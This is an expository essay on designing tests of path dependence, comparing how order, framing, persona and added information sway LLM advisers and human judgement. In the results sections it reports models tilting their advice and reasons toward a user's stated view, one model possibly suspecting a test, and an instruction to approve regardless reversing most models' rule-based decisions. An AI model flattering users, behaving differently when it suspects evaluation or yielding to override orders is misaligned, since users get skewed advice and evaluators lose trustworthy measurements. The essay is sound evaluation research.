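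*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) included both relevant and irrelevant additions in its 48,000 simulated conversations. In one conversation, a hotel guest who wants to expose the resort's misconduct learns that armed guards search every departing visitor's devices, which bears on what the guest should do. In others, the user makes an irrelevant remark about the lovely weather. Irrelevant text also helps test the effect of length, because adding facts makes a conversation longer. If Owen's endpoint moves as much after irrelevant text of the same length as it does after the carers' accounts, the content of the accounts probably didn't move it.

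The tester should also record how the accounts are chosen and, ideally, tell the user. If someone hand-picked three unhappy carers, Owen would learn as much about the person who picked them as about caring. To measure the effect of information, the tester should add or remove whole accounts without changing their style, because replacing three vivid stories with a table of the same facts changes the framing.

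Owen might hear the accounts and still reach the same conclusion for good reasons, perhaps because he had already expected the broken nights. A stronger check uses a fact that nobody could sensibly ignore, such as his mother's doctor discovering that a medicine caused most of her confusion and that she should recover within weeks. If Owen's stand-in still resigns to become a full-time carer, something is wrong with the setup, and the tester should find out what before interpreting any other result.

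### The procedure

With the factors settled, the design takes nine steps.

1. **Fix the question and the starting profile.** "Should Owen leave his job within three months to care for his mother full time?" is better than "What should Owen do?", because every run then answers the same thing. The profile sets out what he knows, what he cares about and how undecided he is, and it never changes between runs. The format of the answer must stay fixed too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only where the instructions appeared, or whether the explanation came before the verdict, the verdicts agreed just 67.6% of the time.

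2. **Build and check a pool of arguments.** Each argument has to make sense in any position and to be about as long as the others. People other than the author should then check the variants. Two reviewers of 100 rewritten dilemmas in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, though only 94% passed every check. The remaining problems included shifts in tone and awkwardly placed sentences. The researchers also kept the model that wrote the variants out of the set of models that judged them, in case it favoured its own prose.

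3. **Choose the levels.** A *level* is one setting of a factor, such as the supportive persona. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small pilot to find out which factors cause most of the variation, so that the main test can concentrate on those.

4. **Draw the orders.** A few arguments allow every order. A longer list calls for a random sample or a balanced set.

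5. **Cross the factors.** In a *full factorial* design, every level of each factor appears with every combination of the others. This is how the tester catches interactions between factors.

6. **Add exact repeats.** Each condition needs several runs that are identical in everything the tester controls.

7. **Start each run without memory of the others.** Kilov and colleagues collected every response in a separate request with no other context. Chat products that remember earlier conversations need that feature switched off. It is also wise to shuffle the sequence in which the runs take place, because a company may update its model halfway through the test.

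8. **Record the endpoint on a fixed scale, with a grader who does not know the condition.** The grader should see only the user's closing statement, without the adviser's remarks, which would give away the persona.

9. **Register the analysis beforehand.** The tester writes down and dates the main comparisons, the expected results and the rules for awkward cases before the first run.

Grading the replies needs more care than it usually gets. Tennant and colleagues had a language model place each reply on a nine-point scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it". In a checked sample, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time. Finer categories can make grading less reliable. Two people who sorted free-form replies into van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five categories of blame agreed on 66.1% of them, but they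 agreed on whether the narrator was to blame in 88.7%. A plain yes or no can miss a real shift in Owen's leaning, so it makes sense to record a finer grade as well.

The choice of grader can matter more than the factors under test. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the panel of AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Kilov and colleagues compare using one model to judge another's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework. This objection is weaker when the grader only has to report which option Owen chose, not judge whether he chose well.

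The labels and order of the options in the closing question can also bias the answer. Satla and Nagaraj gave two models the same four meaningless labels in changing orders. One model picked the label RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, regardless of its position. The other picked the first label all 50 times. "Leave or stay?" and "Stay or leave?" should therefore appear equally often in every condition.

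Registration guards against testers searching through four factors and several ways of scoring until they find something striking. Messing likens unmeasured variation of this kind to *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. He cites a re-evaluation in which a suitable choice of model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects. The registered rules should also cover runs that never reach a conclusion. In Satla and Nagaraj's maze-like navigation tasks, one model reached its goal in only 9 of 192 attempts with the full map in view. The other 183 ended because its answers were cut off, so it would have been a mistake to count them as wrong turns.

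### What exact repeats are for

Satla and Nagaraj's experiment shows why a flip rate means little without a control. They asked 41 versions of language models 60 reasoning questions, each in its original form, with the options relabelled, with the options reordered, and again as a byte-for-byte copy of the original. Differences between the answers to the original and to the identical copy cannot come from presentation, so they subtracted these from the effect of relabelling or reordering and called the remainder the excess.

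For ten of the model versions, reordering the options changed 113 of 500 answers (22.6%), while repeating the identical question changed 26 (5.2%), an excess of 17.4 percentage points for reordering. Without the repeat as a control, the whole 22.6% would look like sensitivity to order. For another thirteen versions, with different settings, reordering changed two of 645 answers and repetition changed one, so these models barely reacted to order.

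A total score would have hidden much of this. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after the researchers relabelled the options, but eleven of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. An exact repeat of the test changed four answers. In Owen's case, too, the same share of runs could end in "leave" in two conditions even if many matched runs ended differently.

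Variation between identical runs can account for an entire result. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that surface edits to a story, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the models' verdicts. But the models disagreed with themselves 4% to 13% of the time on identical stories, so the edits may have had almost no effect. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range.

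Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, to zero doesn't fully eliminate chance. The ten versions that changed 26 answers on an exact repeat already had a requested temperature of zero. Messing adds that the setting hides uncertainty without removing it. If a model is almost evenly split between telling Owen to leave and telling him to stay, a temperature of zero will tend to produce the slightly more likely answer every time, which makes a near-tie look like a firm view. A test meant to inform users should run at the settings that users get.

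One repeat per question was enough for Satla and Nagaraj because they averaged over many questions. As they note, a single repeat cannot show what caused any individual switch. Owen has only one question, so he needs several repeats of each condition.

### How many orders are enough?

Each new argument multiplies the number of possible orders. Four arguments have 24 orders, eight have 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320, and ten have 3,628,800. If each run took a minute, testing every order would take 28 days for eight arguments and nearly seven years for ten, even with only one framing.

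The tester can run a random sample of the 40,320 orders instead of all of them. The precision of the estimate depends on how many orders are in the sample and hardly at all on how many exist, which is also why opinion polls work in large countries. With 100 orders, the share that ends in "leave" will usually be within about ten percentage points of the share across all 40,320. With 400, it will usually be within five.

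Random sampling is much worse at finding rare exceptions. If 1% of the orders would reverse Owen's decision, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A tester who finds no reversals can report that they are uncommon, but not that they never happen.

Small random samples can also be lopsided, with one argument coming first far more often than the rest. A *Latin square* prevents this. It is a set of orders in which each argument occupies each position exactly once. With four arguments, A to D, these four orders are enough:

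| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

This square is also *balanced*, meaning that each argument directly follows every other argument exactly once. If B has a special effect when it directly follows A, that effect appears in only one order and cannot distort the whole comparison. Eight arguments need only eight such orders. However, most longer sequences never occur. No order in the table starts with A and then C, for example, so the square cannot be used to test whether that opening is powerful. A sensible compromise is to draw several balanced squares at random by shuffling which argument gets which letter.

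The rest of the design can also be kept small. In the safety benchmark, Messing estimated that three prompts and three judges would reduce the standard error, a measure of imprecision, by 49% at nine times the original cost. A full factorial design with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. A full factorial is affordable when each factor has two levels, but quickly becomes wasteful when each has five.

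### Scripted arguments or fresh ones

A real adviser composes its next argument in response to what Owen says, rather than reading it from a list. Should the test allow this?

A script gives every run the same arguments word for word, so a different endpoint can only come from the factors under test or from chance. If the adviser writes fresh arguments, a challenging persona may produce stronger arguments as well as a sharper tone, and the tester won't know which of the two changed Owen's conclusion. Runs with fresh arguments also don't fit the definition of path dependence, which requires the same material on both paths.

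Tennant and colleagues scripted the user's side of each conversation and let the adviser reply freely. They had a language model write new facts that opposed the adviser's current recommendation, then reused those facts in other versions of the same conversation. But the adviser sometimes leant the other way in those versions, so a reused fact could end up supporting its recommendation. To avoid this, they advise future researchers to keep the conversation identical until the new fact is introduced.

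Generated material can also include details the tester didn't ask for. The instructions in that study called for a time limit or a physical constraint. In a dilemma about whether to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops for a charity event, the model wrote that the user had ten minutes left, but also that the charity's main donor publicly boycotted the shop. The boycott is a separate and fairly strong reason against buying there, so a tester who attributed the adviser's change of mind to time pressure would be wrong.

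Still, an early remark can lock a conversation into one topic, and a test that only swaps two scripted steps can't capture this, though it is one of the main ways a conversation can go astray. If Owen mentions early on how tired he is at work, the adviser may spend the rest of the session on burnout, and the cost of care never comes up. It is probably best to script most runs and do a smaller number with fresh arguments. If endpoints vary much more in the fresh runs, the likely reason is the adviser's choice of arguments, and the tester can read the transcripts to see which ones were missing.

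### One message or several turns

The tester can put all eight arguments in a single message or deliver them one at a time, with a reply from Owen after each. A single message takes less effort and ensures that Owen has all the arguments in front of him when he decides, but it may hide the effect the test is meant to detect. In Tennant and colleagues' conversations, the order of the arguments had a significant average effect only when they came in separate turns.

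Presenting each argument in a separate turn lets a person commit to a view along the way. If Owen answers the first argument with "yes, I've basically decided to go", he has already stated a decision when he reads the next one. This is closer to how people consult an adviser, but his replies become part of the path, and they differ between runs even when the adviser's lines are the same. A tester who wants identical histories can replace the replies with a fixed acknowledgement such as "I see, go on", though this removes the commitments that may cause the effect.

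Whether to present the arguments in a single message or over several turns should depend on the claim the tester wants to make. If the adviser normally gives one long answer listing the pros and cons, single messages are the right test. If it normally talks a decision through, the arguments should come in turns, because a test with single messages would understate how much the conclusions depend on the path.

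### Owen's 80 runs

Owen's test uses separate turns and a scripted adviser. A simulated user plays Owen from a written profile and replies freely. Every run includes all eight arguments in the pool, four for leaving the job and four for keeping it. Each factor has two levels.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The four arguments for leaving come first | The four arguments for staying come first | The text of each argument and the sequence within each group of four |
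| Framing | Facts about leaving appear as gains ("80 in 100 are still living at home") | The same facts appear as losses ("20 in 100 are no longer living at home") | The figures, and the comparison with paid carers |
| Persona | Supportive remarks between the arguments | Challenging remarks between the arguments | The arguments, and the number and length of the remarks |
| Information set | No accounts from former carers | Accounts from three former carers who gave up work | Everything else, with the accounts always before the first argument |

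Crossing the four factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or *cells*. In one cell, for example, Owen reads the carers' accounts, then hears a challenging adviser present the arguments for leaving first, in terms of gains. Each cell gets five runs, for a total of 80. The five runs in a cell are the same in everything the tester controls, so they serve as exact repeats. Each level of each factor occurs in 40 runs. Each cell also has a partner that differs only in order, another that differs only in framing, and so on, so the tester can compare the two levels of one factor while the other three stay the same.

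Keeping the grid small leaves some of the weaknesses described above. The design covers only two of the 40,320 orders, chosen to differ as much as possible in which side comes first, so it provides no evidence about the rest. It also has only one wording for each framing. A larger version would follow the same logic but sample many orders and use several wordings for each framing.

At the end of each run, the simulated Owen explains what he has decided. A grader who sees only that statement scores it from 0 (certain to stay in the job) to 100 (certain to leave), and a score of 50 or more counts as "leave". Before the first run, the tester registers what they expect to happen. They expect order, framing and persona to change the score no more than it varies between exact repeats. They expect the accounts, which describe broken nights and trouble finding work again, to make Owen less inclined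 to leave.

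## How much do AI advisers' conclusions move when the path changes?

In tests on language models similar to Owen's, changes in order, framing and persona have often affected the results more than chance does. Almost all of these tests record the adviser's verdict, not a person's conclusion.

Tennant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran the test closest to Owen's. They used 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, half from everyday life and half about choices that an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has one argument for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the arguments, whether they came in one message or two, the user's opinion (none, in favour or against) and the extra material (none, or a relevant or irrelevant remark, each in ordinary type or in capitals). Testing every combination took 60 conversations for each dilemma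 and model, or 48,000 in all. The four models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Their makers have since released newer models, which could be steadier or less steady.

### The last argument counts for more

Swapping the order of the two arguments reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the arguments across two messages, instead of putting both in one, reversed it in 10% to 24%.

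On average, the second argument had more influence, which psychologists call a *recency effect*. The table shows the size of this effect, calculated from the study's statistical model. Each figure is the odds of a more favourable recommendation when the argument for the action comes last, divided by the odds when it comes first, so 1 means that order makes no difference.

| Model | Arguments in separate messages | Both in one message |
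|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 |

If an adviser recommended an action half the time when the argument for it came first, an odds ratio of 1.6 would mean it recommended the action about 62% of the time when that argument came last. The effects were statistically significant only when the arguments came in separate messages.

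This is probably because a model reads a whole message before it starts to write, so it can weigh two arguments against each other if they arrive together. When they arrive separately, it gives a full answer based on the first before it receives the second. In one conversation, the hotel guest who has discovered the resort's misconduct first mentions that they could simply enjoy their holiday. Claude replies that enjoyment is a weak reason to keep quiet and asks what is going on. The guest then reveals that the resort exploits local people and damages the environment, and Claude tells them to act.

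Tennant and colleagues suggest in a footnote that models may be bad at tracking the state of a conversation. They also point out that a user who raises an argument late may be using it to persuade the model. The model would then be treating the argument's position as a hint about what the user thinks, much as the human listeners in Igou and Bless's experiments treated it as a hint about importance. The design can't separate these explanations, though telling the model that the order is random would test the second.

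In these short exchanges, the latest message tended to outweigh the first, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the opening remark determined the conclusion. Longer conversations might behave differently, because an early remark has more time to influence which questions come up.

Much of the effect of splitting up the arguments comes from this recency effect. When the argument against the action came last, all four models gave less favourable advice than they did after a single message. When the argument for it came last, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro became reliably more favourable.

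### How many of the flips are chance?

Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, because more seeds would have cost too much. Without exact repeats, nobody can tell how many of the verdicts would have flipped even if the conversation had stayed the same. Some of Satla and Nagaraj's models changed 5% of their multiple-choice answers on an exact repeat, and free-form advice on a finely balanced dilemma presumably varies more.

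The direction of the flips is better evidence of an order effect than their number, because random flips should go both ways about equally often. In an invented example, reversing the order flips 20 verdicts in 100, with 14 moving towards the last argument and 6 towards the first. Even if all 6 were due to chance, chance should account for only about 6 of the 14, leaving at least 8 due to order. All four models leaned towards the last argument when the arguments came in separate messages, so order had a real effect there, though probably a smaller one than the raw flip rates suggest. When the arguments came in a single message, there was almost no lean. Any flips there could be pure chance, or order could push verdicts towards the first argument in some dilemmas and towards the last in others.

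Another weakness is that Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the advice of all four models, including its own. Its ratings sometimes differed from those of human raters, so grading errors must have created some false flips. But these errors probably didn't cause the recency effect, because the grader was given the dilemma and the answer but not the order of the arguments.

The conversations were also short, with at most five turns. The debate started from one argument on each side, whereas Owen hears four per side. With eight arguments, the last one might matter less because it is one of many, or the model might change its answer several times.

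### When the user has already said what they think

In two thirds of the conversations, the user also stated an opinion. The script fixed the model's first reply as "Well, what do you think you should do?", and the user answered that they should or should not take the action.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro then moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In individual cases the shift could reach 1.5 points, enough to turn a clear no into a clear yes. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

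Tennant and colleagues argue that models adapt their reasons as well as their verdicts to the user's view, and call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*. They had a language model look for passages that justified what the user wanted. In one, a model told an artist to think of an ordinary job as a patron rather than as giving up. These passages were more common when the user had stated a view, and in the models that shifted more. But the search also found them in conversations where the user had stated no view, so some of this may be a general habit of making people feel better about their options.

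Whether the shift is a fault depends on the dilemma. A user's inclination to buy cheap supplies for a charity event doesn't change the conditions in the sweatshops that made them. But if Ines says she thinks she should take the job, she has told the adviser something about what she wants, and it would be odd to ignore that.

### Wording often decides whether the model commits itself

Models also respond to whether a prompt uses gain or loss wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this on 240 synthetic decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal claims. Their prompts gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, and the model had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The seven models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

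The answer changed in 32.4% of matched cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. Almost all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". In 92% of the changes, the loss wording turned a yes into an "uncertain" or an "uncertain" into a no. Loss wording also made the models rate the action as riskier, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%.

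This could determine whether an adviser describes Owen's decision as a close call or tells him to keep his job.

Zhang and colleagues ran exact repeats with three of the models. Answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for different wordings, so chance explains only a small part of the effect. They also tried two remedies. Giving both probabilities in every prompt cut the changes to 6.7%, about the same as for exact repeats. Telling the model to work out the other probability cut them only to 22.8%. The first remedy works partly because it makes the two prompts nearly identical, but that is no reason to avoid it. An adviser could restate Owen's figures both ways before answering, which would make the advice more consistent, though not necessarily better.

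A retest of a finding about OpenAI's models shows even more clearly how non-answers can be mistaken for a moral view. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, favoured sacrificing one person to save five more often than GPT-4o did. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) retested GPT-4o with the question they had used, "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of runs and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it answered yes in 99%.

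Those two questions are not quite equivalent, because an action can be permissible without being what one should do. But Himmelreich also tried a version that kept "should I" and described the situation in full, whereas the original had only named the trolley problem. GPT-4o's answer was then yes every time. The answers from the other three models in the retest, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini, were mostly yes in every version.

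Results were more mixed in the footbridge case, in which saving the five means pushing someone to their death. GPT-4o almost always answered no, whatever the wording. GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 7% of runs with the original question, but in 92% when asked whether pushing is permissible. It may be biased towards answering yes, since it did so in the lever case even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

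The answers also varied with the date of the test. GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever question in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026, but in 14% of 100 runs nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters in between. A tester who shuffles the order of the runs avoids mistaking a change like this for an effect of persona.

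Descriptions can also favour one set of values over another. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite scenarios in ways meant to favour the option a model had originally rejected. This reversed an average of 28.6% of decisions in three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Plain paraphrases reversed about 18%, so the slant accounts for much less than the full 28.6%. Descriptions that appealed to particular values had the strongest effect, reversing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. More vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase.

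The researchers count these rewrites as preserving the facts, which is debatable. In one example, a post with a harmful ideology is rewritten as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A human moderator would probably take these as different reports about the post, and it isn't obvious that a model should treat them the same.

### The form in which the model has to answer

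Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing how they asked for a verdict could affect it more than editing the story. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was to blame in conflicts from an online forum. The table shows how often the verdict on 100 unedited posts changed when the model was asked to explain before giving its verdict instead of after, or when the instructions moved to the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the developer's instructions. The last column shows how often three identical runs did not all give the same verdict, measured on the full set of posts.

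| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 9.8% |

The first two columns probably overstate the effect on ordinary posts. This part of the study used equal numbers of posts from four categories of blame. Across the whole collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party in the conflict, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The sample therefore contains an unusually large share of contested cases, so comparing these columns with the last one, or with the effect of small edits to the story, is not quite fair. Even so, the sampling probably doesn't account for all of the 39% for GPT-4.1.

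A third variant gave the model only the post, with no instructions, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Verdicts that the narrator alone was at fault fell from 38% to 9%, and many replies offered support and practical advice without blaming anyone. Changing the way of asking moved 1,715 verdicts from blaming the narrator to excusing them, and only 395 in the other direction. A benchmark that requires a label may therefore make a model seem much harsher than it is in ordinary use.

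Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that only 35.7% of the combinations of model and post received the same verdict under all three protocols. This figure seems to include the free-form replies, which a language model sorted into five categories. Its choices matched human raters' only 48% to 56% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from the sorting. On unedited posts, about 65% of verdicts stayed the same across the three protocols that asked for a label. The sorting was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame at all, so the large drop in blame is easier to trust than the 35.7% figure.

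Even relabelling the options can change a model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an experiment in which models decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the choices of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. They also found that the original experiment had not spread the types of people evenly across the two labels. If elderly people appear more often under Case 1 and a model tends to pick Case 1, the model will seem to have a view about age. With balanced data, some models showed no significant preference on several of the characteristics tested and chose more or less at random.

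### Personas and the order of experts

A persona can give a model the outlook of a profession. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the case of a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether infections cause such cases. The researchers gave language models the same medical record and told each to act as a different specialist. The neurologist persona was sceptical of a link to infection, the rheumatologist persona found it plausible, and the psychiatrist persona attributed the symptoms to ordinary obsessive-compulsive disorder with an abrupt start.

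They then had the child see the neurologist, the psychiatrist and the rheumatologist in all six possible orders, three times each. During each run, they asked a simulated paediatrician how convinced it was that an infection was responsible. The rheumatologist had the most influence when seen early. Notes written early in the case also kept influencing later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes reduced the effect.

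This looks like the reverse of the recency effect, but the setup was very different. The notes stayed in a shared record that every later specialist read and added to, so an early opinion could spread through the whole case. The advisers in Tennant and colleagues' study talked to one user about two arguments.

The experiment is weak evidence of path dependence as defined here, because changing the order of the specialists also changed the information they had. The simulator produced lab results only when a specialist ordered the test, so if the rheumatologist came first, later doctors could see results that would not have existed yet in another order. The experiment also covered only one case in 18 runs, which is too few to separate the influence of a profession from the quirks of one simulated patient.

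The paediatrician's opinion also depended on how the researchers asked for it. After three encounters, its answer was still sceptical when they asked directly whether an infection was responsible, but an infection-related syndrome was already at the top of its list when they began by asking for the ten most likely diagnoses.

### Where models hold steady

Many changes to the path have no visible effect. When users in Tennant and colleagues' conversations interrupted with a remark about the lovely weather, the average verdict moved by less than 0.03 points in every model. Putting the remarks in capitals made no difference either. By contrast, relevant facts moved verdicts on the everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 points. Changes in opposite directions could cancel out in an average, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked each verdict separately and found that their small edits also changed little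 more than chance would.

Emotional stories can have just as little effect when clear rules apply. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. Some prompts added a harrowing account of the applicant's hardship, and others added a neutral passage of the same length on a topic such as a botanical garden. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B.

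The rate of favourable decisions differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two kinds of prompt, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Only 2.9% of matched decisions changed, about equally often in each direction. The models did respond to decisive facts. When the researchers changed one, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models reached the new correct decision 82% of the time overall, and at least 97% of the time in the loan and triage cases. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documents were good enough.

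The prompts told the models that personal stories were inadmissible, but Chun and Elkins report that the result held without this instruction. However, an order to approve the request regardless reversed decisions in seven of the eight models. Chun and Elkins also estimate that the stories had about a hundredth of their usual effect on people. That comparison is loose because the human figures come from other experiments, such as studies of jurors told to disregard evidence.

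Owen's question depends almost entirely on how the adviser weighs the reasons, while a mortgage rule leaves nothing to weigh. The same contrast appears within the moral studies. In the forum conflicts, verdicts that blamed the other party changed in 9% of cases when the researchers altered the text, while verdicts that blamed nobody changed in 54%. Oh and Demberg likewise found that models answered accurately across different prompts when a scenario contained no real conflict of values. Models seem to be steady when a rule or a clear imbalance of reasons settles the question, and when the added material is obviously irrelevant. They are much less steady when the reasons are closely balanced and the change could be taken as a hint about what matters or what kind of answer the user wants, as is the case for most decisions that people agonise over.

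Models that reason for longer still change their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), which changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall. When the models rechecked their conclusions under every protocol, their verdicts agreed across protocols 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never rechecked. This is probably because models recheck more on hard cases, where verdicts also tend to change, and not because rechecking causes the disagreement.

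Steady advice can also be less responsive to new information. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion, but its advice also changed least in response to relevant facts. In the dilemmas about AI agents, new facts in favour of an action shifted its advice by only 0.15 points on average. When the hotel guest explained that armed guards were searching everyone's devices, Claude objected that "Each round of this conversation has escalated constraints to justify inaction." It sensibly advised the guest to memorise the details and report them once safely home. Tennant and colleagues suggest that Claude may have suspected a test, in which case it might respond more readily to a real user.

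Exact repeats give some warning of which questions are fragile. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, a model's verdict was about twice as likely to flip after an edit on posts where it often varied between identical runs as on posts where it rarely did. A few repeats of Owen's question would therefore be an easy first check. But a model that always gives the same verdict on repeats can still depend heavily on how the question is put. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three identical runs for 96% of the posts, yet changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved.

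## Can the test be run on a real person?

Language models are convenient to test because every run can start with an empty memory. But if Ines talks through the job offer today and again next week with the arguments in a different order, she will start the second conversation knowing all the arguments. She will also have already made a decision and perhaps told her father about it. Medical researchers call this problem *carry-over*, because the first treatment still has an effect when the second begins.

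Carry-over could make Ines look steadier than she is, or less steady. She may repeat her first answer to avoid contradicting herself, which would hide an effect of order. Or she may have spent the week regretting how quickly she dismissed her father's fall, and change her mind because of that rather than the new order. Even a simple question can change someone's mind. In the interviews behind *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), about who should receive a donated kidney, two participants who were asked for their reasons changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants matter.

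Researchers have several ways round the problem, but each answers a slightly different question from the one Ines would ask.

### Different people on different paths

The simplest way to run the test on real people is to assign each person to one path at random and compare the groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used random orders to test whether professional philosophers are less affected by order than other people. The order effects were about as large in philosophers as in two comparison groups.

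A follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave expertise and reflection a better chance to help. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated the trolley case, in which a runaway boxcar can be diverted, and the footbridge case, in which half the questionnaires used a trapdoor instead of a push.

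People rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting and pushing got the same rating from 24% of people when diverting came first and from 45% when pushing came first.

Philosophers were about as susceptible to the effect of order as everyone else. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This doubled the median time on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds, but did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases well, considered themselves experts on them or said they had a stable opinion beforehand.

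The comparison between philosophers and others is strong evidence, because the study was large enough to detect a small difference. The comparisons among philosophers rest on much smaller groups, such as 99 ethics specialists. A minute and a half of thinking alone about a puzzle is also very little reflection, so the result doesn't rule out that a long conversation would help.

These order effects also aren't quite path dependence as defined here. People who rated the diverting case first had not yet read about pushing anyone, so they had less to go on. A fairer test is to ask a question at the end, once everyone has read both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers said yes if the diverting case had come first, and 46% if the pushing case had. In the follow-up, the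 figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect disappeared. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the second questionnaire contained different cases, and that only 66 philosophers answered it under conditions close to the original. Igou and Bless's listeners heard every argument before giving their opinion, and order still influenced them, but for moral principles the evidence is mixed.

Random assignment cannot show exactly how many people the order affects, but it does set limits. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 24 would rate diverting and pushing equally in one order and 45 would in the other. If the 24 are all among the 45, the order affects 21 people. If the two groups don't overlap, it affects 69. A bigger sample would not narrow this range, because nobody takes both paths. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar criticism of framing research in *Moral framing effects within subjects*,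 arguing that comparing different people cannot, on its own, accurately show the extent of framing effects or whether they make moral judgements unreliable.

The design also needs a lot of people. Suppose 45% of people in Owen's position leave work after one order and 55% after the other. A tester would need nearly 400 people on each path to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### How much people vary when nothing changes

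Owen's 80 runs included exact repeats, and a test on people needs something similar. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) came close in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people to decide which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came back in every session. To stop participants from recognising them, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their characteristics.

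In the second of the two studies, which had 52 participants in the final analysis, people picked their usual patient more than 99% of the time in the three easy choices and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six choices.

These figures make people look steadier than a flip rate would. Someone who picks the same patient in eight sessions out of ten counts as 80% stable, but their answers in two of the ten sessions chosen at random would differ 36% of the time. Given how much participants varied, the results for the controversial choices imply an average flip rate of roughly 20%. So if 20% of people changed their answer when a tester swapped the order of the arguments, the swap might have had no effect. Part of the 20% average flip rate could itself be an order effect, though, since the layout on the screen kept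 changing.

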